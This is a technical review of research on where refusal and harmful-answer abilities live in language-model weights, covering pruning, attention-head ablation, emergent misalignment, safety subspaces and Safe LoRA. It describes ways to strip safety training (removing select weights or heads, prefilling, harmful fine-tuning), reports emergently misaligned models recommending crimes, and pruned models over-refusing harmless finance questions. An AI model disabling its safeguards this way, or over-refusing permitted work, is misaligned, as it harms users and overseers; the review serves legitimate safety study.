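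Several activations can also be vital together even when none is vital alone. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest number of activations (which they call neurons) whose removal ruins a model, and in some models it was only three. When they asked one 70-billion-weight model for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 74% with one of its three critical activations removed and 46% with two removed, and Paris was still the top answer in both cases. With all three removed, the probability fell to 0.0005%.

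If an experimenter removed a super weight and measured only refusals, the weight would look like an extremely compact safety mechanism. This may be part of what happened when Wei and colleagues removed the top safety weights. Apple lists a super weight for Llama 2 7B, and a weight with such large inputs should get a very high Wanda score on any text, including refusals. Taking the set difference should keep it from being removed, because it would rank just as high on ordinary text.

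### Telling compliance from gibberish

Wei and colleagues' test for refusal phrases counts gibberish as a successful attack. *REFLECTOR* (2026) gives the example of a model that outputs only "####".

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the scoring method affects the attack success rate. They ran eight kinds of attack on three unpruned models and scored the answers in two ways, by checking for refusal phrases and by using a second language model as judge. The average success rate was 68.3% with the phrase check and 26.8% with the judge. The gap was widest for attacks that translate the request into a less common language, which scored 96.0% with the phrase check and 2.7% with the judge. On one of the models, 31 of 50 final replies merely translated the request back into English.

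Nguyen and colleagues also gave an unmodified Llama-2-7B-chat 50 plain harmful requests, 100 times each. The phrase test counted at least one answer to every request as a success, but the judge did so for only half the requests. Some of the answers that passed the phrase test were incoherent or off topic. The five-answer test in the pruning study is a smaller version of this procedure on the same model. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check their judge against human ratings, so the true rates could differ from both figures, but a gap this wide makes the phrase test hard to trust.

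The measure of utility should show when a model is broken, but multiple-choice tasks can miss severe damage to a model's writing. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the super weights from OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, meaning it predicted text about as badly as if it were picking at random from 42,000 tokens. Yet its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

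That is a problem for the main result, because a model that writes nonsense would be scored as complying with harmful requests and could still keep much of its multiple-choice accuracy. Pruning 2.41% of the weights lowered accuracy from 58% to 51%, which is compatible with serious damage to the model's writing. It would help to know how many of the 92 "successful" replies answered the request. In normal use, this objection is weaker for the models with under 1% of their weights removed, because they still wrote proper refusals.

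The result may not apply beyond Llama 2. Wei and colleagues chose this family because few other open models at the time had such thorough safety training. Both of their models refuse bluntly and come from one developer, so the 3% figure is weak evidence of how a model with different training would behave.

### Disabling single attention heads

Later studies removed whole attention heads and found strong effects in more models. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled heads in Llama-2-7B-chat by making them attend equally to every token so far. A head disabled this way still passes information along, but it can no longer give more weight to important words. They scored each head by how much disabling it changed the model's output on harmful requests.

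Disabling the top-scoring head for each request, which altered about 0.006% of the weights, raised attack success from 4% to 64%. Disabling the same head for every request worked about as well, raising attack success by 63 percentage points on one set of requests and 58 on another. Most of the other 1,023 heads had almost no effect. In Vicuna, a chat model built on the same base model, the rise was smaller, from 27% to 55%.

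Zhou and colleagues also scored attacks by checking for refusal phrases, but they read through outputs, extended the list of phrases, and counted very short or repetitive replies as failed attacks. Attack success peaked with about three heads disabled and then fell, because the model began to produce nonsense. Checking for refusal phrases alone would have counted that nonsense as further success.

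Zhou and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that removing attention heads works poorly, probably because the two groups selected heads differently. Wei and colleagues used probes, which find the hundreds of heads that contain information about harm. Zhou and colleagues looked for the very few heads that change the model's answer when disabled.

It is less clear that the model needs this head's output to refuse. Zhou and colleagues also tried shrinking heads' output almost to zero instead of blurring their attention. When they did this to the same heads for every request, attack success rose by at most 3 percentage points, even with heads chosen specifically for this test. The two methods picked mostly different heads, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that misleading output from a head may harm refusal more than no output at all.

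Zhou and colleagues replaced all the attention weights in the chat model with those of the original base model, and the model remained nearly as safe. So although damaging one attention head can disable refusal, the changes that safety training made to the attention weights are hardly needed for it. The head probably does something the model learned in pretraining, such as recognising what a request is about, and refusal relies on it. Vicuna's safety heads overlap with Llama 2's, which fits this explanation.

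The same uncertainty applies to the weights that Wei and colleagues set to zero, since pruning can remove older abilities as well as what safety training added. Resetting the weights to their values in the base Llama 2 model instead would help to distinguish these two effects.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the head experiments to Llama 3 and two generations of Qwen, and used a safety classifier to judge the replies. They ranked heads by how strongly their outputs point along the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Disabling a limited number of heads again made harmful answers much more common. With 50 of its 1,024 heads disabled, Llama 3 wrote fluent harmful answers rather than gibberish.

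The older Qwen model began 4% of its replies with "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean" when 100 heads were disabled, and 46% when 200 were. A phrase test would count these replies as refusals, although the model was probably confused, so phrase tests can overcount refusals as well as undercount them. Huang and colleagues also found the important heads mainly in the middle and later layers, while Zhou and colleagues had found them mostly in early ones.

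Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) report in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that interfering with one MLP neuron overcame most refusals in seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models.

Training can spread refusal over more attention heads. Huang and colleagues trained their models further on refusals while randomly switching off heads, so that the models could not rely on any particular few. Afterwards, disabling heads weakened safety much more gradually. Known attacks that had succeeded 38% to 100% of the time now succeeded at most 21% of the time, and usually almost never. However, Huang and colleagues compared these models with the originals, without the extra training, so some of the improvement may come from the additional refusals rather than from spreading refusal over more heads.

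## Removing the weights behind harmful answers and emergent misalignment

Refusal stops a chat model from giving harmful answers but doesn't remove its ability to write them, so a model that stops refusing can give them straight away. Orgad and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that produce these answers. They removed these weights from the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B, then bypassed refusal to see what the models would still write.

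They removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Wei and colleagues had removed about 150 million from a slightly smaller model to stop it refusing.

### Why the sign of the score matters

Like Wei and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues started from the SNIP score, but they kept its sign:

s = w × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss on harmful answers. If s is negative, removing the weight raises this loss and makes harmful answers less likely. If s is positive, removing the weight makes them more likely.

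Suppose weight A is 0.5 with a slope of 0.08, and weight B is 0.1 with a slope of −0.4. Multiplying each weight by its slope gives A a score of +0.04 and B a score of −0.04. Removing A makes harmful answers more likely, and removing B makes them less likely. A ranking that ignores the sign scores both at 0.04, so it would remove both, and the effects would roughly cancel. When Orgad and colleagues removed weights of the wrong sign from real models, the models became more harmful.

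To compute the score, they needed examples of harmful answers, which chat models normally refuse to write, so they disabled refusal in a copy of each model. They then had the copy answer 412 requests from AdvBench, the test set Wei and colleagues had used.

Orgad and colleagues then scored every weight again on 412 ordinary instructions and protected the top-ranked ones from removal, much as in Wei and colleagues' set difference. This second ranking ignores the score's sign because removing a weight that strongly affects ordinary answers is risky whatever the direction of its effect, and because they considered the sign less reliable here.

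### Harmful answers after pruning

Most of the tests used requests from another public set, HEx-PHI. A classifier called StrongREJECT scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1, rather than checking for refusal phrases. To get past refusal, Orgad and colleagues often used prefilling, which forces the reply to begin with the opening words of a compliant answer.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen2.5 14B, before | After |
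|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness with prefilling (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Refusal of plain harmful requests | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |
| Average on standard language tests | 63% | 58% | 66% | 62% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 6.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

The pruned models could clearly still write. They had to produce the trivia answers instead of choosing from a list, and their perplexity hardly rose. Wei and colleagues had much weaker evidence that pruning left their models intact. On harmful requests, however, the coherence of Qwen's replies fell from 0.96 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of its harmless replies may simply have been incoherent.

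Si, Li and colleagues (2026) also removed weights linked to unsafe behaviour, using a score that needs no gradients, and reported little loss of utility.

Pruning also protected the models against attacks that had not been used to choose the weights. The table shows harmfulness scores before and after pruning.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on harmless instructions | 0.30 → 0.04 | 0.20 → 0.08 | 0.22 → 0.15 |
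| Long prompts full of examples of compliance | 0.43 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.02 | 0.24 → 0.01 |
| Translation combined with a known jailbreak prompt | 0.24 → 0.00 | 0.15 → 0.00 | 0.34 → 0.00 |

Pruning protected the models unevenly. Long prompts still worked fairly well against the pruned Llama model, and training on harmless data undid most of the benefit in the largest Qwen model.

These scores don't show whether a pruned model has lost the ability to write harmful answers or just refuses more. Across models and amounts of pruning, harmfulness under prefilling tended to fall more where refusals rose more, with a correlation of 0.66. Orgad and colleagues therefore also tested the pruned models with refusal disabled and prefilling applied. On AdvBench requests, pruning still reduced harmfulness by 82% to 95% while lowering trivia accuracy by at most five points.

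On HEx-PHI, the same double attack was more successful. Llama's harmfulness fell only from about 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned 32B model still scored 0.46. AdvBench is an easier test for this method because it also supplied the requests used to score the weights. The AdvBench figures also use the pruning settings that worked best on the test requests themselves. Pruning therefore weakens the ability itself to give harmful answers, but Llama kept about half of that ability on new requests.

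### Refusing harmless questions

The pruned models also became too cautious. Orgad and colleagues wrote harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to some of the requests that chat models learn to refuse. Llama refused 2% of them before pruning. Afterwards, it refused 70% and fully answered only 12%.

The Qwen models still answered about 90% of these questions, but the 14B model apologised first in 73% of cases and the 32B model in 46%, whereas neither had apologised before pruning. General tests of ability miss this damage because few of their questions are close to anything harmful. Pruning also made the models somewhat worse at following detailed instructions.

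### Random weights, next-ranked weights and factual knowledge

Orgad and colleagues also tested removing random weights, a control missing from Wei and colleagues' main experiment. Each random set had the same number of weights in each matrix as the chosen set, and the same distribution of weight sizes. Removing these sets changed neither harmfulness nor utility, so the choice of weights matters. But removing so few random weights would be unlikely to have much effect anyway.

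A harder comparison kept the chosen weights and removed those ranked just below them. This also reduced harmfulness, but by less than removing the chosen weights did. The difference was large in the Qwen models and modest in Llama, where removing the lower-ranked weights also damaged instruction following more. The ranking is therefore informative, but weights outside the chosen set also contribute to harmful answers, and in Llama the lower-ranked weights seem to serve much of the same function.

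Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, edited weights to make models answer truthfully even when instructed to lie. They scored each weight by its size multiplied by how much more active its input is under instructions to lie than under instructions to be truthful, then rescaled the top 4% in each matrix. Across five models, this raised the share of honest answers from 63% to 85%. Choosing the weights by set difference instead raised it to 77%, although the two methods selected almost entirely different weights (Jaccard index of at most 0.04).

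In their last control, Orgad and colleagues pruned factual knowledge in the same way, scoring weights on answers to trivia questions. As trivia accuracy fell, the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. The method therefore can't isolate every ability, but this result is not surprising, because factual knowledge is very broad and many harmful answers depend on facts. A narrow and harmless ability, such as writing recipes, would have been a fairer comparison. If pruning could isolate that too, harmful answers would not be unusual in being separable from other abilities.

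### One set of weights for many kinds of harm

Removing weights chosen using one type of harmful request also reduced harmful answers to other types. This suggests that the weights support something common to harmful answers, such as complying with a request the model has classified as harmful, more than they support knowledge of particular subjects.

The sets of weights for different types of harm also overlapped more with each other than with the set for trivia. That comparison is weaker, because trivia answers are short facts while harmful answers are usually long and often give instructions. Two types of harmful answer could share weights just because they are similar in format.

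The few weights behind harmful answers are widely scattered across layers. Orgad and colleagues repeated the removal within limited ranges of layers. For refusal, five to seven consecutive layers were enough to match the effect of removing the chosen weights everywhere. For harmful answers, no quarter of the network was enough in any of the three models. A well-placed half of the layers matched the full effect in Llama, but no half was enough in either Qwen model. A small number of weights therefore doesn't imply a compact module in one part of the network.

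### Writing harmful answers and recognising harm

Orgad and colleagues compared the ability to write harmful answers with three related abilities: refusing harmful requests, detecting them, and explaining why they are harmful. If all four depended on the same weights, a model that could no longer write harmful answers should also have trouble recognising harmful requests.

After pruning, the models could still recognize most harmful requests. Llama identified essentially all of them, and Qwen 14B identified 90%. On a scale from 1 to 5, the quality of explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in Qwen. However, Llama also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2% before pruning. This is probably the same excessive caution that appeared in the finance questions.

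The experimenters had to use prefilling to get these answers. Without it, the pruned models refused almost every request to explain why something was harmful, whereas the original Qwen model almost never refused. That would make such a model harder to use for content moderation, even if the knowledge is still there.

Removing the weights for refusal damaged the model's understanding more. When Orgad and colleagues applied Wei and colleagues' method to Qwen 14B, the quality of its explanations fell from 5.0 to 2.4. When asked why a request about pirating software was harmful, the model replied that "pirate software" was ambiguous and could refer to games about pirates. Its sentences were fluent, so a test of fluency alone would not have revealed the problem.

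The sets of weights for the four abilities had Jaccard indices below 0.033, which Orgad and colleagues describe as largely disjoint. Largely disjoint sets can still overlap far more than they would by chance. Two random sets that each hold 0.001% of the weights would have an index of only about 0.000005, so an index of 0.01 would be 2,000 times higher than chance.

### How alignment training changes the picture

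Pruning was much less effective on Llama's base model, which has had no safety training. When trivia accuracy was allowed to fall by at most five points, pruning reduced the base model's harmfulness under prefilling by 48%, compared with 92% for the chat version. Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training gathers the ability to write harmful answers into a small set of weights, an effect they call compression.

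They traced this through the training of OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness for a loss of at most ten points of trivia accuracy. Ten points is a large allowance, since the fully trained model started at only 45%.

| OLMo-3 7B after | With prefilling | With refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 47% | not tested |
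| Mid-training | 55% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 78% | not tested |
| SFT | 82% | 39% |
| DPO (preference training) | 98% | 94% |
| RL | 99% | 96% |

After SFT, pruning seems to work mainly by strengthening refusal, because most of the benefit vanishes when refusal is disabled, whereas most of it remains after DPO. Under a stricter limit of five points of accuracy loss, the reductions with refusal disabled were 39% after SFT, 83% after DPO and 73% after RL, so the large increase is still between SFT and DPO.

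Mistral 7B fits this account. Its chat version has had instruction training but no explicit safety training. Pruning reduced its harmfulness by 90% under prefilling, but by only 40% when refusal was also disabled.

The base versions of Qwen fit the pattern less well. Under prefilling, pruning reduced their harmfulness by about 93%, nearly as much as in the chat versions. Orgad and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data already included examples of refusal, and the 14B base model did refuse or add warnings in 48% of its replies before pruning. But that rate can't confirm their explanation, because they tested only chat models with refusal disabled.

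The OLMo results come from one training run, in which each stage changed much more than safety. Preference training may have concentrated the ability to produce harmful answers in fewer weights, or it may only have made harmful answers look less like ordinary ones, so that the scores separate the two more easily. Orgad and colleagues agree that a more controlled experiment is needed. One option is to give two copies of the same SFT model preference training, one with safety examples and one without.

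Pruning also separated harmful answers from general ability better in larger models. It failed in the smallest Qwen chat model, which has 1.5 billion weights. In the 7B model it succeeded but considerably reduced utility, and the separation was cleanest in the 14B and 32B models. If the trend continues, this kind of pruning would be more useful in current large models than in the small ones that researchers often study.

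### Training the ability back in

Pruning does not erase what a model knows. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on a few dozen harmful examples, much of the harmful behaviour returned. In several of their paired examples, the pruned model's answer scored only about a tenth lower on StrongREJECT than the original model's.

Those scores overstate the recovery. A second language model rated how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions. After the same fine-tuning, the unpruned models had a median rating of 9 out of 10, while the pruned models had more low ratings. Some of the pruned models' answers had the headings and numbered steps of a real answer but contained nothing usable. Even so, anyone who can fine-tune a pruned model can undo much of the protection, which makes the method a weak safeguard for models with publicly available weights.

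Orgad and colleagues claim that the chosen weights are necessary for harmful answers, but not that they are sufficient. Sufficiency would be hard to test by grafting the weights into another model, because even the original pretrained model can write harmful text, and there is no obvious model that can't. The claim of necessity is also limited, because harmful answers return after fine-tuning. The weights matter in the model as it stands, but either the model can learn to do without them or a little training can rebuild them.

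### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). After they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48.

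Orgad and colleagues tested whether this spread from narrow to broad depends on a small set of weights. They used three datasets of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance. They used 1,000 examples from each to score the original model's weights, and removed the weights that most supported writing such advice. They then fine-tuned the pruned model on the remaining 5,000 examples.

A judge model scored the answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as emergent misalignment if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence and was unrelated to the subject of the fine-tuning. Without the last condition, a model trained on risky financial advice could count as broadly misaligned for giving such advice when asked how to make money quickly.

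The pruned models showed much less emergent misalignment, while removing random weights of matching sizes did not help. In one example, a user says she has had enough of her husband. When both were fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the unpruned Qwen model suggested stealing from him to gain leverage, while the pruned model suggested couples therapy.

Pruning reduced the spread of bad advice to other subjects without stopping the models from learning to give it on the fine-tuning subject. Orgad and colleagues asked for advice on the fine-tuning subject and had a judge rate how bad the answers were from 0 to 10. Before fine-tuning, the original models averaged at most 0.54. Fine-tuning raised the ratings to about the same high level in pruned and unpruned models, even on the examples used to choose which weights to prune.

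Removing weights chosen with one kind of bad advice also reduced the misalignment caused by the other kinds. This transfer is stronger evidence than the results within a single subject, because for those Orgad and colleagues chose the pruning settings that gave the least misalignment on that subject. Removing the weights behind ordinary harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally and by much less, so complying with harmful requests and becoming broadly misaligned seem to depend on partly different weights.

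This pruning also harmed performance in at least one case. Removing the weights chosen with the extreme sports advice made Qwen 14B significantly worse at coding. Orgad and colleagues think this may be due to the particular settings.

Emergent misalignment is also hard to measure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from it after only a few good examples, largely because the good and bad training answers differed in length. Orgad and colleagues' comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because the pruned and unpruned models were trained on the same examples, but pruning could still change the style of the answers in ways that affect the judge's ratings.

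Orgad and colleagues removed the weights before fine-tuning, and this timing may be important. Nadaf used the same Qwen 14B model and the same three kinds of bad advice, but edited the weights of models that were already misaligned. Three different edits failed to remove the misalignment. These edits targeted directions in the weight matrices instead of single weights, so timing may not be the only reason for the difference. Nadaf did prevent the misalignment by blocking certain activations during training, but the model then also failed to learn the narrow behaviour, which Orgad and colleagues' pruned models still learned.

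## Looking for safety in low-rank parts of weight matrices

In the failed attempts to remove misalignment, Nadaf edited whole directions in the weight matrices instead of single weights. Other researchers have looked for refusal in such directions, with conflicting results. Wei and colleagues found a handful of directions that Llama 2's refusals depend on. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five models and found no directions specific to safety.

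### Singular value decomposition

A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the matrix into rank-one parts, each of which responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction:

M = s₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + s₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is the input direction, u is the output direction, and the singular value s is how much the matrix stretches an input along v. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. The parts are ordered from the largest s to the smallest.

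Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves the input (1, −1) as it is. The singular values are therefore 3 and 1, and the matrix is the sum of two parts (semicolons separate the rows):

[2, 1; 1, 2] = [1.5, 1.5; 1.5, 1.5] + [0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5]

The first part is a rank-one matrix. Its squared entries add up to 9, compared with 10 for the full matrix, so it holds 90% of the squared size. No other rank-one matrix is closer to the full matrix.

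Several directions together span a subspace. For example, the 100 strongest output directions of a matrix with 4,096 outputs span a 100-dimensional subspace of its output space. Papers in this area often call each rank-one part a "rank".

### Directions that refusals depend on

An SVD of the weights alone ignores which inputs the matrix actually receives. Wei and colleagues therefore applied it to a layer's outputs, in a method they call ActSVD. They collected the inputs X that a matrix W receives while the model writes refusals, and took the SVD of the outputs WX. If the columns of U are the r strongest output directions, the best rank-r replacement for W on this text is

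Ŵ = U Uᵀ W

The factor U Uᵀ is a projection that keeps the part of each output in the chosen directions and discards the rest. A replacement for W of rank r can only produce an output matrix of rank r or less. The closest such matrix to WX consists of the r strongest parts of WX. U Uᵀ W produces exactly this matrix, so no other replacement of rank r can come closer to the original outputs.

The two-by-two matrix shows why the data matter. If the inputs are (4, −4) and (1, 1), the outputs are (4, −4) and (3, 3). The first output is longer, so ActSVD ranks the direction (1, −1) first, even though the matrix stretches the direction (1, 1) more.

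Removing only the top safety direction from each matrix cut Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy on ordinary tasks from 58% to 38%, which is about as accurate as guessing. This is likely because ActSVD does not subtract the average output first. The top direction then mostly follows that average, which is probably similar for refusals and other text.

Wei and colleagues therefore ran ActSVD a second time on ordinary instructions and answers, and protected the directions that matter there. If Π_s projects onto the top safety directions and Π_u onto the top utility directions, they subtracted

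ΔW = (I − Π_u) Π_s W

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Suppose a layer's output is (1, 2), the safety direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the utility direction is (1, 0). The part of the output along the safety direction is (1.32, 1.76). Taking out its utility component leaves (0, 1.76), and subtracting that from the output gives (1, 0.24). The first coordinate, which ordinary tasks use, keeps its value. This orthogonal projection does the same job as the set difference in weight-level pruning.

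Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks was enough to break refusal in the 7B model. In one case, Wei and colleagues removed at most six ranks from each matrix. Attack success rose to 71% in normal use, 97% with adversarial text and 91% with five answers per request, while accuracy stayed at 58%. Pruning individual weights had raised normal-use success above 90%, but it also lowered accuracy by seven points.

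Safety was harder to remove from the 13B model without lowering its accuracy. With up to 120 of 5,120 ranks removed, four of the five best results had attack success of only 30% to 41% in normal use, with accuracy of 60% to 62%. The fifth reached 91% attack success, but its accuracy fell to 52%. In these experiments, any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a successful attack, and there was no comparison with random directions.

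A change of six ranks is also larger than it sounds, because even a rank-one change can alter every entry of a matrix, and Wei and colleagues changed every large matrix in every layer. The result shows that refusal depends on few directions, but not that it depends on few weights.

### Testing the weight difference for a safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues started from the weight differences between the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Some proposed defences assume that the strongest directions of this difference encode safety. If so, harmful fine-tuning should act through those directions more than useful fine-tuning does.

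They fine-tuned each aligned model separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers, then split each resulting weight update Δ into two parts. Let P be the projection onto the subspace spanned by the k strongest output directions of the alignment difference. Parallel projection keeps the part of Δ inside this subspace, PΔ, and orthogonal projection keeps the rest, (I − P)Δ. If the subspace is spanned by (1, 0), for example, an update of (3, 4) splits into a parallel part (3, 0) and an orthogonal part (0, 4). They then added one part or the other to the aligned model and tested the result.

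One control used k directions picked at random from the same alignment difference, and the other used directions from a random matrix.

Measured by squared size, harmful updates were no more concentrated in the top directions than useful ones. The top half of the directions held about half of either update, and so did a random half. But the part of an update in the top half had more effect on behaviour than the part in a random half. The table shows how much of fine-tuning's full effect remained when the update kept only half of the directions. The shares are based on accuracy on GSM8K and a judge model's harmfulness scores from 1 to 5. The top and random halves come from the same alignment difference.

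| Model | Accuracy gain, top half | Accuracy gain, random half | Rise in harmfulness, top half | Rise in harmfulness, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 0% | 44% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 43% | 56% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 21% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions strengthen learning of any kind, whether useful or harmful. However, in four of the five models, the top half had a larger advantage over the random half for harmful training than for useful training. This might mean that the top directions strengthen safety-related changes slightly more than others, or it might be noise. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 7 points in the largest Qwen model, so one point of accuracy changes its share of that gain by 14 percentage points.

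The second experiment was closer to what a defence would have to do. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then tried to filter out the harmful part by orthogonal projection. As they removed more directions, accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing the top directions worked worse than removing random ones, because accuracy fell faster while harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

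Keeping half of the mixed update gave similar results. In Llama 2 7B, the top half of the directions gave an accuracy of 25% and a harmfulness score of 2.15, and a random half gave 26% and 2.09. The full update gave 30% and 3.08. Any preference for harmful changes in the first experiment evidently did not help separate them from useful ones.

### Overlap between updates and between activations

The third experiment looked for a safety subspace anywhere in the weights, not just in the top directions of the alignment difference. Ponkshe and colleagues took the strongest directions of three updates (useful, harmful and alignment) and measured how much each pair of subspaces overlaps:

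overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀ Q₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the directions of the two subspaces, k₁ and k₂ are their dimensions, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. For random subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the expected overlap is max(k₁, k₂)/d.

All pairs of update subspaces overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful subspaces were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. They should have been if alignment and harmful training push the same safety mechanism in opposite directions. In the models that Ponkshe and colleagues had safety-tuned themselves, the useful and safety updates were the closest pair.

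This comparison is confounded because the useful and harmful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, while the model's developer had produced the alignment update separately. Sharing a starting point and settings could make two updates similar regardless of what the model was trained to do.

The fourth experiment applied the same measure to activations. Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models, and recorded the activations in every layer at the last generated token. Activations from the mathematics and harmful prompts overlapped more than expected by chance, and sometimes more than those from the two harmful sets overlapped with each other. The results were similar for earlier tokens, and when harmless prompts from a dataset about refusals replaced the mathematics prompts.

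This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two groups can share a subspace and still be easy to separate. Suppose every harmful prompt gives an activation of +1 along some axis and every harmless prompt gives −1. Both groups span the same line, so their overlap is 1, yet the sign separates them perfectly. Wei and colleagues' probes accurately classified instructions as harmful or harmless in many attention heads. Overlap also doesn't depend on the sign of weight changes, so it can't distinguish an update that strengthens refusal from one that reverses it.

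In the two smaller Qwen models, Ponkshe and colleagues found that general knowledge stayed stable under all the projections and that the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts, so the harmfulness scores don't just reflect broken or overcautious models. Projecting a single layer at a time did not separate safety from learning in these models either. The weight experiments gave the same result for a Llama 3.2 1B model that the team had safety-tuned with DPO.

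The main experiments, which used the paper's own safety tuning, are less informative because that tuning barely worked. It lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the official chat version. The tuned model still answers most harmful requests, so its weight difference is a poor place to look for safety.

### Whether the two results conflict

Both studies found that the strongest directions matter for everything the model does, whether they come from outputs during refusals or from the alignment difference. Wei and colleagues found directions more specific to refusal only after removing those that ordinary tasks use, a step Ponkshe and colleagues did not try.

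They also took their directions from different sources. Layer outputs depend on everything in the finished chat model, including what it learned in pretraining, while the weight difference contains only what alignment training changed. Those changes include following instructions and writing in a helpful style, as well as refusing.

The two groups also asked different questions. Wei and colleagues asked which directions the model needs in order to refuse, while Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether later harmful training can be separated from later useful training. Answering one doesn't settle the other, because a model could depend on six directions for refusal and still learn harmful behaviour through hundreds of others.

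The subspaces also differ in size. The smallest one Ponkshe and colleagues tested held 1% of the directions, or about 40 in a matrix with 4,096 outputs, and the next held 25%. When the harmful update was restricted to the smallest subspace, Llama 2 7B's harmfulness rose only from 1.74 to 1.81. The experiment therefore had little chance of detecting anything special about a few directions.

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, found that a few directions of the weight difference can be enough for refusal. They trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B for safety with DPO, using different amounts of data. They then added only the strongest directions of each weight difference to the base model, as a low-rank graft. Six ranks per matrix brought attack success back to about zero in the Llama model trained on the most data, and three were enough in the other models. In that Llama model, the top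 ten ranks hold only about 15% of the squared size of the weight difference.

This shows that the top directions are sufficient for refusing, at least on 100 requests from AdvBench, but they may not be specific to refusing. The same few ranks may also carry most of what the model learned about being helpful, so Perin and colleagues' result is compatible with the finding that the top directions strengthen learning of every kind.

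A direct test is possible because Wei and colleagues and Ponkshe and colleagues both used Llama 2 7B, and both methods produce output directions of the same matrices. The first step would be to measure whether the refusal directions from ActSVD overlap with the top directions of the alignment difference more than expected by chance. The second would be to repeat the projections of harmful and useful updates with the ActSVD directions, using the same number of random directions as a control. If removing the ActSVD directions reduced the harmful update's effect much more than the useful update's, refusal would be separable in the sense that Ponkshe and colleagues reject.

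The reverse experiment would take the top directions of the alignment difference, exclude any parts that ordinary tasks use, and reset the rest to base-model values. If the model then stopped refusing without losing accuracy, the weight difference would contain a refusal-specific part that the published experiments did not find.

### Safe LoRA

Several defences already assume that safety has its own low-rank directions. Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's safety even when the training data are harmless, and Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, tried to prevent this by correcting the fine-tuning update afterwards. For each matrix they computed the alignment difference V and a second matrix

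C = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If C changes the direction of the fine-tuning update ΔW by more than a set amount, Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW. The idea is to keep only the part of the update that agrees with alignment.

After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-chat answered 96% of harmful requests. With Safe LoRA applied to every adapted matrix, it answered 3%, the same as before fine-tuning.

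In a more realistic test, the fine-tuning data combined the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogues to summarise. Safe LoRA corrected only 7 matrices, about 11% of those adapted, and attack success fell from 45% to 9%. The summary score fell only from 50.7 to 49.8, compared with 34 before fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B needed corrections to about 35% of its adapted matrices, and attack success fell from 21% to 10%.

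These are good results, but the explanation is doubtful. A true projection leaves anything inside the subspace unchanged, whereas C multiplies each output direction of V by s²/‖V‖, where s is that direction's singular value. For a square matrix, the average of these factors equals the root-mean-square entry of V. If chat training typically changed each weight by 0.001, C shrinks an update about a thousandfold on average, though less in the directions with the largest singular values.

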